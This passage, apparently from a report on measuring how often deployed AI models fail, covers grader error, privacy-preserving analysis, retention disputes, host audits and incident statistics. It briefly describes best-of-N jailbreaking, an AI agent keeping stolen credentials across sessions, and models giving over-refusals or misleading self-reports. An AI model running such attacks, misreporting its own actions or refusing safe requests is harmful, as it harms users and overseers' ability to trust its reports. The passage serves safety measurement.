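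Human oversight is also hard to judge from the record. Claude estimated that 73% of the tool calls had a person involved in some way. Manual checks showed that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats these estimates as upper bounds. But a customer may review an agent's work later, outside the record, which would make the true share higher. The developer can't tell from its own records which of these two errors is larger.

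A model's account of its own actions can also mislead a grader, so the grader should check it against tool calls and other records where these exist.

A grader's quality can depend as much on the model it grades as on the subject of the questions. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026), graders marked two models' answers to exam questions. The paper measures a grader's quality by r − f, the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen formula, which is 0 for a grader no better than chance. On biology questions, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.18 when it graded Gemma 3 12B and 0.53 when it graded Qwen 2.5 7B. Using a grader's error rates on one model to correct the results for both can make the better model appear worse, with high apparent confidence.

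The Gemma answers in Fiedler's results were probably just harder to grade. Mistral Large, from a different company, had almost as big a gap on the same questions, scoring 0.09 on Gemma 3 and 0.38 on Qwen 2.5, so the results don't show that graders favour models like themselves. If graders did favour similar models, or shared their blind spots, this would be a serious problem for developers, which often grade their own models with their own models, as OpenAI did in the study by Williams and colleagues. A developer can check for this in safety labels by having a grader from another company label the same sample, then asking experts to settle the disagreements without knowing which grader gave which label.

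The developer therefore needs separate error rates for each context and each model version it compares. It rarely has enough expert time to measure them for every customer. A reasonable compromise is to group customers with similar subjects, languages and users, give the grader each product's instructions, and have experts read what the grader flags in every group.

### When nobody may read the records

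Privacy rules sometimes let a model label conversations but forbid people to read them. In that case, a developer can test its grader on other data. Before three outside research groups used Anthropic Insights on Claude conversations, Anthropic ran their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Researchers can find some badly worded questions this way, but not all. Anthropic later removed all results for one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected the wording had produced misleading descriptions.

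A trial on public data also can't establish a grader's error rates on private data. Anthropic notes that public datasets lean towards casual use, so they may contain few of the professional conversations that are hard to grade. It also warns against using the tool's open-ended descriptions to measure how common harms are, partly because the published accuracy figures cover only conversation topics, not judgments of the model's behaviour.

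Other methods can supply some of the missing evidence. Staff can write conversations that contain known failures and pass them through the grader to test its sensitivity to those kinds of failure. Some users may agree to let people read their conversations, although they may differ from users who refuse. A business customer's own staff could read its flagged conversations and report only how many contained real failures.

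If none of this is possible, the flag rate still gives an upper limit on the true rate. With 11.8 flags per 10,000 conversations and a sensitivity of at least 90%, the true rate is at most about 13 per 10,000, apart from sampling error, and could be as low as zero.

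## Deployments whose records other companies hold

To calculate even an upper limit like this, the developer has to run a grader on the conversations. In the example, 15 million conversations a month go through customers who keep their own records, and the developer may not be able to grade any of those conversations. How much it can learn depends on its arrangement with each customer. The table lists these arrangements from the most access to the least.

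| What the developer gets | What it can measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Full sessions | Failures that build up over many steps, how long an agent works alone, when people step in | Anything that happens outside the session |
| Separate requests | Failures visible in one request and the conversation sent with it | Which requests belong to the same task |
| Permission for its software to scan records in the customer's storage | Whatever the software looks for | Whether the software was right, unless the customer checks |
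| Summary reports from the customer | Failures that the customer counted | Whatever the customer didn't look for or doesn't disclose |
| Volume of use | The channel's share of total use | The failure rate |

Developers sometimes hold records of full sessions even for other companies' products. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes a service called Claude Managed Agents, in which Anthropic runs a customer's agents and keeps the transcripts until the customer deletes them. Many privacy-conscious customers have zero data retention, which means the developer keeps no record of their inputs and outputs. They can't use the standard version of this service under that arrangement. The fullest records therefore come from customers with fewer restrictions on their data, and a failure rate measured on those records may be a poor estimate of the rate for agents in a bank or a hospital.

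Even under zero data retention, Anthropic may keep conversations for up to two years if its automated systems flag them. It may also keep usage statistics from Claude Code if the customer has turned on metrics logging. The flagged conversations show some of the ways people misuse the model, but they aren't a random sample, and they leave out any misuse that the automated systems missed.

A developer could also count failures without keeping any text. Its software would label each conversation, update a tally and discard the conversation. This could work for unsafe doses, because a single conversation is enough to show one. But nobody could check the labels later, and because this failure is so rare, most of the tally could be false alarms.

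If a customer counts the failures, the developer needs to know how. Suppose a customer with 2 million conversations a month reports 12 unsafe doses. If the 12 came from complaints, they are of very little use for estimating the failure rate. If pharmacists found them in a random sample of 20,000 conversations, the rate is 6 per 10,000, with a 95% Wilson interval of 3.4 to 10.5. A useful report would give the definition of a failure, the number of conversations reviewed, how they were chosen, and who or what labelled them. Customers that agree to report may also have safer products than those that refuse.

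### Analysing records that staff can't read

A developer that holds records may still not let its staff read them. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, for example, employees can't read retained business conversations by default, and a small group of approved reviewers gets access only in cases such as a safety flag. Privacy-preserving analysis lets a developer extract totals from such records:

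1. A model reads each record and fills in a set of attributes, such as the subject, whether the assistant recommended an unsafe dose and whether a person approved the action.
2. The system puts similar records into groups and gives each group a short description.
3. It drops every group that has too few records or comes from too few customers.
4. Staff see descriptions, counts and averages for the remaining groups, but no individual records.

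The minimum number of customers exists because a group of a thousand records from one customer would effectively describe that customer's business. Anthropic applies both kinds of minimum in its research on agents, and acknowledges that the results leave out tasks that only a few customers perform.

These minimums can hide the failures that a safety assessment is meant to find. Suppose the developer analyses 200,000 conversations from customers with retained records, and the system drops any group with fewer than 50 conversations or 10 customers. At a failure rate of 5 per 10,000, about 100 of the conversations should contain unsafe doses. If the system groups these by medicine and they are split equally among ten medicines, each group has about 10 conversations, so the system drops them all and staff see no unsafe doses.

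A larger sample only partly solves this. With 10 million conversations there would be about 5,000 unsafe doses, and most groups would be large enough to keep. But if one customer's faulty product produced 2,000 of those doses, and they fell into separate groups, those groups would still be dropped for having fewer than 10 customers. The developer would count 3,000 failures and report 3 per 10,000 instead of 5. This could easily happen, because a few customers probably account for most failures.

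It is safer to choose the label in advance and add it up over all the records before the system drops anything. The minimums then limit how finely staff can break down the total but don't change it.

Group averages can hide severe cases too. If a group contains 99 actions with a risk score of 1 and one with a score of 10, its average is 1.09. A developer could avoid this by also reporting how many actions in each group scored above some threshold.

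### What Anthropic learned about agents

The most informative public example of this kind of analysis is Anthropic's February 2026 study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls that thousands of customers' agents made through its public API, but it had access to whole sessions from Claude Code, its own programming product.

For each API tool call, Claude read the customer's instructions and the conversation up to that point, then scored the action from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk of 1 meant that an error would have no consequences, and a risk of 10 meant that it could cause substantial harm. Claude also judged whether the agent had safeguards, whether a person was involved and whether the action was reversible:

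- 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.
- 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way.
- 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer.

Most groups of actions had low average risk. Moving reactive chemicals in laboratories (4.8) and retrieving patients' medical records (4.4) were among the highest. Anthropic uses the scores mainly to compare actions and puts less weight on any single score. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, so the overall percentages mostly reflect a field in which people can test an agent's work fairly easily. The percentages for medicine or finance could be much worse without changing the overall ones much.

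Because the sample is so large, the 95% interval for the 0.8% is narrow, about 0.78% to 0.82%. Grader errors could matter far more. If Claude wrongly marked one reversible action in 125 as irreversible, that alone would produce 0.8%. The three percentages also don't show how often the problems occur together. Anywhere from none to all of the irreversible actions could have happened without a person involved, and a developer should probably worry about that combination most.

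With whole sessions, Anthropic could measure things that single calls can't show, such as the length of Claude Code's turns, the stretches of work between starting and stopping. Half of the turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. But the minimum length of the longest 0.1% rose from 25 minutes or slightly less in late September 2025 to more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat.

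Session data also changed how Anthropic interpreted the drop in human approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. A developer that saw only the approval figures might conclude that experienced users were paying less attention. Anthropic's explanation is that people stop approving every step and start intervening when something goes wrong. This seems plausible, though experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

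In the API data, 87% of calls on the simplest tasks appeared to have a person involved, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic couldn't check whether people supervised the complex tasks in some other way, because it couldn't reliably link separate requests into sessions. It could see what led up to a call, but not how later calls used the result. An agent might read a confidential file in one request and post its contents online in another, and neither request would look alarming by itself.

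Sampling tool calls also gives long tasks more weight. Suppose agents carry out 90 short tasks with 2 calls each and 10 long tasks with 200 calls each, and people supervise only the short ones. People are then involved in 90% of tasks but only 8% of calls, because the long tasks account for 2,000 of the 2,180 calls. Both figures are correct, but a developer that wants to know how often people delegate a task without supervision needs the figure for tasks.

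Test traffic is harder to correct for. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the apparent theft of access keys and the agents' financial trades were real or simulated. If most of the risky actions were tests, real use is safer than it appears in the data. Customers could resolve much of this uncertainty by marking their test traffic, and they could also report any human review that Anthropic can't see.

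### The dispute over 30 days of records

This study relied on records that Anthropic could analyse. In June 2026 the company tried to extend its access to data from customers with zero-retention agreements. From 9 June, it required 30 days' retention of all prompts and outputs for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most capable models at the time, on every platform that offered them. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* notes that the rule overrode existing agreements. Consumers saw no change because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

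Anthropic's main argument was that some attacks are visible only across many requests. One is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt until one works. If each variation has a 1% chance of working, an attacker who sends 300 has about a 95% chance of at least one success. A filter that checks one request at a time has to stop every variation, while software that checks requests together could recognise the pattern early. Larger operations are also hard to recognise from single requests. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes an attack on roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

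Retention can also protect customers, which is the more grounded argument for it according to the security blog ai.rud.is (2026). Someone who steals a company's API key can use the model to attack that company's own systems or staff, and each request may look like ordinary work. Anthropic reported that it had seen such attacks and had caught several only by looking beyond individual requests.

These are good reasons to keep records, but they don't establish that 30 days is the right length. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that Anthropic argued only for storing data for "a meaningful period of time". Detecting a burst of jailbreak attempts might require only an hour of records, but a patient attacker could spread an attack over two months.

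Many customers had built their contracts around the promise that nobody would keep their data. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) gives the fullest account of their objections. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers models from several companies through a service called Bedrock. With earlier models, customers' data had stayed inside AWS, but to use Fable 5, they had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, whose staff might review them.

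Regulated companies would therefore have to amend their data agreements and reconsider the legal basis for each use. One commenter wrote that their organisation couldn't legally share health data without a separate contract with Anthropic. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, warned that US authorities could request European companies' records from Anthropic. InfoQ relies on Farris and a few Reddit users, so its coverage explains the objections but gives little indication of how widespread they were.

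Anthropic had expected the policy to "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to a company report that Metz quotes in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. Competition from OpenAI, which still offered zero retention on its most advanced models, added to the pressure. But OpenAI acknowledged the same technical problem in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026): its existing safety checks for such customers examined each interaction separately.

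OpenAI proposed Private Safety Processing as a solution and was testing it with early customers in August. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), the system would look for patterns across related interactions and send OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal, not the prompts or responses.

### Records in the customer's cloud

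Anthropic announced a similar compromise in September. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says it worked on the compromise with more than 100 customers, including large banks. Many accepted automated monitoring but wanted to control where the records were kept and to have their own staff do any human review. Help Net Security describes these customers as a self-selected group of large buyers, so their approval doesn't show that the wider market is satisfied.

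Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer stores its conversations in its own cloud account and controls the encryption keys. Automated software scans a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and the use of stolen credentials. If it finds something, it sends the customer an alert called a Safety Case, and the customer's security team decides what to do. Anthropic also gets an alert, but Metz reports that Anthropic can't see the related data.

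Customers now have to staff the alert queue, and Anthropic can't read a conversation to settle a dispute about what happened. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by OpenAI engineer Tetali, lists appeals and incidents among the open challenges for such systems.

The system entered public beta on 23 November 2026. Eligible organisations can use it with Claude directly from Anthropic or through AWS or Google Cloud, but not yet through Microsoft's platform. Salesforce, Stripe and the investment firm Bridgewater evaluated it privately beforehand, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026).

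Even for a customer that has set it up, the system doesn't cover everything. On Anthropic's own platform, it applies to requests through the main API for exchanging messages, but not to data that other features store, such as uploaded files or batch job results. Claude Managed Agents doesn't run sessions under this arrangement.

Some customers may also have gone for a time without monitoring across requests. Anthropic promised eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the new system was ready, and AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* gives 31 December 2026 as the end of that period on Bedrock. A developer listing its deployments should record which arrangement each customer uses, because eligibility alone doesn't show that monitoring is running.

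The arrangement on Bedrock has also changed since June. AWS now stores the retained records itself, does any human review of flagged traffic, and shares no inputs or outputs with the companies that made the models. In the new system, too, AWS and Google operate the safeguards for the deployments they manage, and all the data stays in their environments. For those deployments, Anthropic may need the cooperation of both the cloud company and the customer to calculate anything.

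### From alerts to a failure rate

So far, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is a misuse-detection system that mostly produces alerts. A Safety Case includes the category of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. Abdullahi reports in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* that customers review the flagged transcripts and tell Anthropic what they found, and that Anthropic also receives monitoring metadata. In principle, then, Anthropic could combine alerts, customers' verdicts and the volume of use into an indicator.

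Suppose the developer in the example has such a system for all 15 million conversations whose records its customers hold. In one month, the software raises 300 alerts for attempted hacking. The customers review 200 of them and confirm 60. Any number of the 100 unreviewed alerts could be real, so the software has found between 60 and 160 real cases. If it catches only half of all cases, the true number is roughly between 120 and 320.

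The developer can't tell from the alerts whether it catches half of all misuse cases or nine in ten. To estimate this, it would need staged attacks or cases found by other means. It also has to trust customers' verdicts on the alerts, even though a customer may not want to report misuse by its own employees.

Sixty cases in 15 million conversations is better reported as 4 confirmed cases per million conversations than as a failure rate of 0.0004%, because one attack may involve hundreds of conversations. The figure would not show how common unsafe doses are, because the software looks for serious misuse and an unsafe dose is usually an ordinary mistake by the model.

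A developer could adapt the design to measure unsafe doses. The software would draw a random sample of the stored conversations, check it for unsafe doses with a grader, and return only the number of conversations sampled and the number flagged. Customers would need to agree to this extra use of their data. They would also need a way to read the flagged conversations. Exame reports that a customer's staff can't directly read the protected records in the customer's storage, so they might have to use the logs of the customer's own product.

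The customers' staff would have few conversations to read. Suppose the software samples 50,000 of the 15 million conversations at random across all customers, and the true failure rate is 5 per 10,000. The grader from the previous section, which has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, would flag about 72 of them. If the staff checked those 72 correctly, the developer could estimate the channel's failure rate to within about 2 per 10,000 with 95% confidence, without reading any conversations itself.

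## Deployments that leave the developer no records

Some customers that keep their own records will refuse to count or report anything. Downloaded copies are even harder to measure, because the developer often doesn't know who runs them. In the example, these copies handle an estimated 5 million conversations a month. The developer can learn about these deployments by testing them from outside, studying public incident reports, and surveying users or asking them to donate their conversations.

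### Asking two services the same questions

A company that hosts the developer's open-weight model and sells access to it might recommend unsafe doses more often than the developer's own app does. To check, the developer could ask both services the same 1,000 dose questions and have experts label the answers without knowing which service gave them.

| | Host's answer safe | Host's answer unsafe |
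|---|---|---|
| App's answer safe | 955 | 25 |
| App's answer unsafe | 5 | 15 |

The app fails on 2% of the questions and the host on 4%. Only the 30 questions on which they differ help show which is safer, and the host fails on 25 of those. If the two were equally safe, each of the 30 would be like a coin toss, and McNemar's test gives a probability of about 3 in 10,000 for a split at least as uneven as 25 to 5.

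The 95% interval for the difference is 0.9 to 3.1 percentage points. If each service were given a different set of questions, the developer would need about twice as many questions for the same precision, because one set might happen to be harder.

Testing many hosts raises the odds of a false alarm. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) tested five models on the same 300 prompts, each written in seven forms. It compared each model's results on the standard form with its results on the other six, and corrected McNemar's test for the 30 comparisons. Gemma 2 9B complied with 12% of harmful requests in the standard form and 0.33% in one of the others, a clear difference. Llama 3.1 8B's rate rose from 0.67% to 2.33% (from 2 prompts to 7), which was not statistically significant. Detecting a difference that small takes more than 300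 prompts.

The host's 4% is not a prevalence, because the developer doesn't know how many dose questions the host's users ask.

### One model on many hosts

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight Kimi models, has published an unusually detailed comparison of hosts called *K2 Vendor Verifier*. It sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own service. It measures tool calls, but the same design would also work for safety.

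In November 2025, the share of Kimi K2 Thinking's tool calls that were in the correct format ranged from 100% at some hosts to 83% at one called Chutes. A second score measured how closely each host matched the service run by the model's developer, Moonshot AI, in which requests led to tool calls. Because the model's output is partly random, Moonshot's service averaged only 76% when compared with itself. Without that comparison, a host's score of 76% would have looked like a serious fault. Moonshot therefore accepted any host that scored at least 73%. Chutes scored 68% and made 3,657 tool calls, compared with 1,958 by Moonshot's service.

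Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many user reports of poor benchmark results to wrong decoding settings, which control how randomly a model picks its words. Moonshot's service also corrected badly formatted labels for tool calls before they reached the model, so another host could run identical weights and get worse results. vLLM is a popular program for running models, and its *Chasing 100% Accuracy* advises people to use versions of Kimi K2 with updated chat templates, the files that turn a conversation into the text a model reads. A developer that tests only its own service may get better results than other hosts would, because its service includes fixes that theirs lack.

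Moonshot competes with these hosts for customers, so it would be useful for others to repeat its test. Moonshot has published half of the requests, which lets others repeat part of the test, but a host could also tune its service to those requests.

Passing such a test doesn't show that a host's copy is safe. Many hosts compress models to save computing power. *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) describes earlier work in which compression erased safety training while a standard measure of text quality stayed good. Other flaws appeared only after compression.

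A host may run a different model from the one it advertises. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites an audit in which a third of the Llama services tested deviated from the original weights. This is hard to prove from text alone, because honest hosts' set-ups also differ. *AgentProv* (2026) found that hosts' hidden instructions caused text-based audits to wrongly flag honest hosts as having swapped the model. *API-TAIL* (2026) allows for a range of legitimate set-ups, and kept false alarms to 6.9% or less on each of 26 honest services. In 13 of 16 settings, it had at least a 69% chance of detecting that a host was answering a tenth of requests with another model. An unsafe dose matters whatever caused it, but the developer needs to know whether its model was at fault before retraining it.

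The developer can't test every host, so it should favour those that carry the most traffic. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied requests through AI Ping, which routes traffic between hosts. Of the 29 hosts listed there, 23 offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. Another model had a fair number of hosts but little traffic. Old versions also stayed in use after new ones came out, so testing only the latest release would miss some of the model's users.

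### What instructions and fine-tuning change

Products built on the same model also add their own instructions. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models under eight kinds of instruction and separated two effects that a refusal rate mixes together. Let H be the share of unsafe requests a model refuses, F the share of safe requests it refuses, and z the function that converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

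d′ = z(H) − z(F)

measures how well the model tells the two kinds of request apart, and

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

measures its reluctance to refuse.

Instructions to refuse unsafe requests gave an average c of 0.30, compared with 0.55 for instructions to answer directly, and c moved in the same direction for all 13 models. The average d′ stayed close to 2.4. At that d′, the lower c corresponds to refusing about 82% of unsafe requests instead of 74%, and 7% of safe requests instead of 4%. A tester who sent only unsafe requests would miss the increase in refusals of safe ones, so an outside test needs to include both.

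Instructions to clarify increased the share of replies that included a question for the user, from 32% to 47%. A tester therefore has to decide in advance how to score an assistant that asks for the patient's age before giving a dose.

These results are less certain for the strongest models, because Gupta and Tanwisuth tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30 requests each. The final labels for those models also matched a human rater's on just 69% of 105 responses. Real products combine many instructions, and Cartagena and Teixeira's results for GPT-5.2 suggest that tools may make the effects larger.

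Fine-tuning has a less predictable effect on safety. *Safety Direction Adapter* compared Meta's small Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with eight public relatives, which scored an average of 4.9 percentage points lower on safety. That average includes the base model from before instruction training, which is not a fine-tuned copy and scored 17.5 points lower. The other seven averaged 3.1 points lower, ranging from 14.2 points lower to 6.2 points higher. In a second family, based on a Qwen model, average safety did not fall.

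The paper chose well-documented models with varied purposes, including some that were deliberately unsafe, so its averages don't describe the copies people use most. The range of its results is more informative, because it suggests that testing one fine-tuned copy reveals little about another. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned models five times in similar ways and found that even these copies differed in harmfulness. It also warns against testing refusals alone, since a model that refuses most bad requests can still give very harmful answers to the rest.

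### The voting test and the developer interface

The test of chatbots on voting questions, described in the first section, was an outside test of this kind. Dewey Square Group ran it for Innovating for the Public Good, using real voters' questions to test seven products: Claude, ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features, AI Mode and AI Overviews. Across all topics, including candidates and polls, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error. According to NPR, accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude and Copilot produced three quarters of the clear errors, and a quarter of Copilot's answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated.

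Anthropic's objection that some safeguards may have been off in its API could matter a great deal. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) measured how strongly chatbots showed behaviours that could feed a user's delusions, and helpful ones such as suggesting outside help. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the ChatGPT app, and the app referred users to help 40 times as often. With ChatGPT-5 the gap was smaller, and the app behaved worse than the API. Personalisation is one possible reason for such gaps. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) cites evidence that real users' sessions can produce different answers from isolated API calls.

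So the app may be safer or less safe than the API results suggest. The nonprofit replied that its internal comparison found similar results on the API and the web. That comparison is the right kind of evidence, and publishing the paired answers would let outsiders judge it. As with Llama 2, the API results also remain relevant to other companies' products.

According to CBS News' *AI chatbots are serving up wildly inaccurate election information, new study says*, a Meta spokesman went further and called the 2024 voting test's findings "meaningless" because they didn't precisely mirror how people use chatbots. That seems too strong, since a voter who asks the same question could get the same wrong answer. But tests that ask only one question do miss some failures. In 2026, NPR asked five chatbots which candidates to vote for, and all five declined, which is all a single-question test would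 have recorded. NPR then said that the user was in a hurry, and within two or three prompts all but Gemini had provided lists of candidates.

Outside tests also date quickly. Microsoft says it has improved Copilot's election answers, so the October figures may no longer apply.

### Why incident counts mislead

News stories, complaints and lawsuits can reveal failures in products that no tester can reach. But the number of reports is the product of three quantities:

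reports = amount of use × harm per use × share of harms reported.

Suppose the assistant's downloaded copies had the following record over two years.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations a month | 5 million | 8 million |
| Unsafe doses per 10,000 conversations | 10 | 7.5 |
| Unsafe doses a month | 5,000 | 6,000 |
| Share reported | 1 in 500 | 1 in 300 |
| Reports a month | 10 | 20 |

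Reports double even though the failure rate falls by a quarter. Use has grown by 60%, and people have become more willing to report failures, perhaps because a newspaper covered one case. The developer sees only the number of reports, in the last row, which would also have doubled if use and willingness to report had stayed constant and the failure rate had doubled.

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, borrow methods from the tracking of infectious diseases to separate these factors:

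1. Estimate how long incidents take to reach a database, and add those probably still missing from recent months.
2. Divide the count by a measure of use.
3. Adjust for media attention, for example with data on Google searches.
4. Assign each month to one of six phases, which run from no known incidents through rapid expansion to rare and under control.
5. Give the results to experts, who make the final decision.

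Companies testing self-driving cars in California must report every collision within ten days and their total mileage each year, so their records can be used to check incident databases built from news stories. Abraham and colleagues compared these records with one such database. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.12, and allowing for delays of up to six months didn't make it significant. When they assigned phases from each source separately, the phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. The news database contained no incidents in more than half of the months, although California recorded at least one collision every month.

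The paper argues that experts can still learn a lot from news reports, and uses them, for example, to identify when the company Cruise expanded in California in 2022 and when it withdrew in 2023. News reports are a good way to discover deployments, but they show changes in use, not in safety. The important events are also much easier to pick out once the history is known. Incidents per million miles appeared to decline, but a trend that size could easily be chance (p = 0.27).

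Mengesha and colleagues' classification framework starts instead from a precise question of the kind described earlier, then estimates harm and exposure separately. Mengesha and colleagues prefer direct measurements, then combinations of indirect evidence, then ranges from experts. If the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, they give no estimate. The two trends place the problem in one of four categories:

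| | Less harm per use | More harm per use |
|---|---|---|
| More use | Mitigating | Escalating |
| Less use | Receding | Concentrating |

Their study of chatbots and self-harm shows how far the number of reports can diverge from the failure rate. In one database, matching US reports rose from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025, mostly duplicates and general stories. In another, the estimated number of harms rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025, nearly all because of two entries about large groups, one of them based on OpenAI's own statistics. Over the same period, their estimate of the failure rate fell by nearly half, so they classified the problem as mitigating.

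That classification rests on strong assumptions. To estimate exposure, Mengesha and colleagues multiplied the estimated number of US chatbot users by 0.15%, OpenAI's figure for the share of weekly users who show signs of suicidal planning. They used the same percentage for both years and every company's chatbot. Estimated exposure therefore tripled because the estimated number of users grew, and the method couldn't have detected a change in how often people raised the subject. Using their own allowances for error, they found a 32% chance that the trend was too unclear to classify and a 10% chance that the problem was escalating.

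The developer can most dependably use incident reports to find failures it hadn't thought to test for. Ten reports of unsafe doses for children would justify adding questions about children's doses to the outside test, whatever the true rate is.

### Who answers surveys and donates conversations

Surveys can reach people regardless of which product they use. Mengesha and colleagues cite a December 2025 survey in which 32% of US adults had used a chatbot for health information. Of those, about 72% had used ChatGPT and 47% Gemini. A developer could ask similar questions to estimate how many people consult products that send it no records.

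Surveys are much worse at measuring rare failures. Most people can't recognise an unsafe dose, and a few will tick the wrong box. If even 1% of users wrongly reported a failure that affects one in a thousand, false reports would far outnumber real ones, as a grader's false alarms can.

Donated conversations avoid this problem, because experts can read what the assistant wrote. ChatGPT users, for instance, can export their full history and give it to researchers without OpenAI's involvement. But volunteers are not typical users. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) judged health conversations from paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, recruited through an online piecework site. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which draws on the same group, notes that many were students. People who mainly use AI inside WhatsApp or a search engine don't appear in the data.

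Entry rules can narrow the group further. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) accepted only people with at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, and collected 138,000 conversations from 300 of them, an average of 460 each. This helps in studying long-term habits but leaves out beginners, who may be the least likely to question a bad answer. *ShareChat* (2025) gathered conversations that users had published through share links, and warns that users probably shared those they considered appropriate or valuable. More than 70% of the conversations came from ChatGPT and less than 1% from Claude.

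People who donate chats on sensitive subjects can differ from other users in ways that affect safety. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), the 237 people who donated their Character.AI chats were more likely to be single, had used chatbots for longer, disclosed more about themselves and reported lower well-being than those who didn't donate. They could also remove sensitive passages before donating. The sample may therefore contain too many vulnerable people and too few of their worst conversations, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

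There is some evidence that people who donate their records sometimes resemble those who don't. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) asked 767 people who had already donated ChatGPT histories for their records from a survey site. The 425 who provided usable records used ChatGPT about as much as the other 342, with medians of 0.252 and 0.259 conversations a day. But all 767 had agreed to donate once, so the comparison is weak evidence about people who always refuse. Among 408 of the donors, 76% also used another AI service, so even a complete ChatGPT history can omit much of a person's AI use.

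Differences in users' willingness to donate their histories can greatly distort the measured failure rate. Suppose 2% of users receive an unsafe dose in a year, and those users are twice as likely as others to donate. The failure would then appear in 3.9% of donated histories. Weighting the donors to match the population's age and country wouldn't correct this, because users who received an unsafe dose would still be overrepresented within each age group and country. The developer could estimate the bias by recruiting donors from its own app, where it can compare their failure rate with everyone else's. The bias may differ among users of other products.

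### Estimating use from downloads

Even the amount of use is uncertain for copies that others run. *The ATOM Report* (2026) measures adoption chiefly by total downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Downloads are public and easy to compare, but a single download may serve a company's million customers or sit unused on a laptop.

The 5 million conversations in the example could come from assuming that people have downloaded the model a million times, 10% of those copies are still in use, and each handles 50 conversations a month. If only 2% were in use and each handled 25 conversations, the total would be 500,000. If 20% were in use and each handled 250, it would be 50 million. The developer's coverage of all use would be 84% with the lower total and 55% with the higher one.

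The developer's download count also misses copies that other people have altered and uploaded again. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that fine-tuned models accounted for 21% of downloads on Hugging Face, models with further general training for 16%, and compressed models for 4%. *The ATOM Report* traces altered copies through a tag that names the original model, so it misses copies without the tag.

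The copies a safety assessor most needs to count, those with their safeguards removed, may be among the hardest to trace. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 12,360 Hugging Face repositories associated with removing models' safeguards. Of these, 8,164 were compressed re-uploads, more than twice the 3,471 original uncensored models. The paper also found 1,643 GitHub projects that built in, recommended or defaulted to an uncensored model, but that count doesn't show whether a project has thousands of users or none.

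Other stand-ins have similar problems. Abraham and colleagues used the GitHub stars given to software projects for deepfake tools, but stars measure interest more than use. Traffic figures from hosts are better because they count actual requests, although they leave out copies on private machines. In the example, monthly totals from the ten largest hosts would probably narrow the range of 500,000 to 50 million more than any refinement of the download count would.

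## Forecasting failure rates before release

Outside tests, incident reports and donated conversations all concern models that people already use. When a developer has to decide whether to release a new version, there is no use to measure yet, and tests built from hard prompts don't show how often users will meet a failure. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI estimate this with a method they call deployment simulation. They give the new model conversations that people had with the old one and count how often its replies fail:

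1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations. For each one, keep the conversation up to and including that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to the real product.
3. Search these replies for kinds of failure that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix a grader for each kind of failure, old or new, and count the replies it flags. The flagged share is the forecast.
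5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare.

The result is a rate per reply, while the rates in the running example are per conversation. If the app's conversations have four replies on average and each failing conversation contains one unsafe dose, 2 failures per 10,000 conversations equals 5 failures per 100,000 replies. If the developer replayed 200,000 messages, it would expect only about 10 failures.

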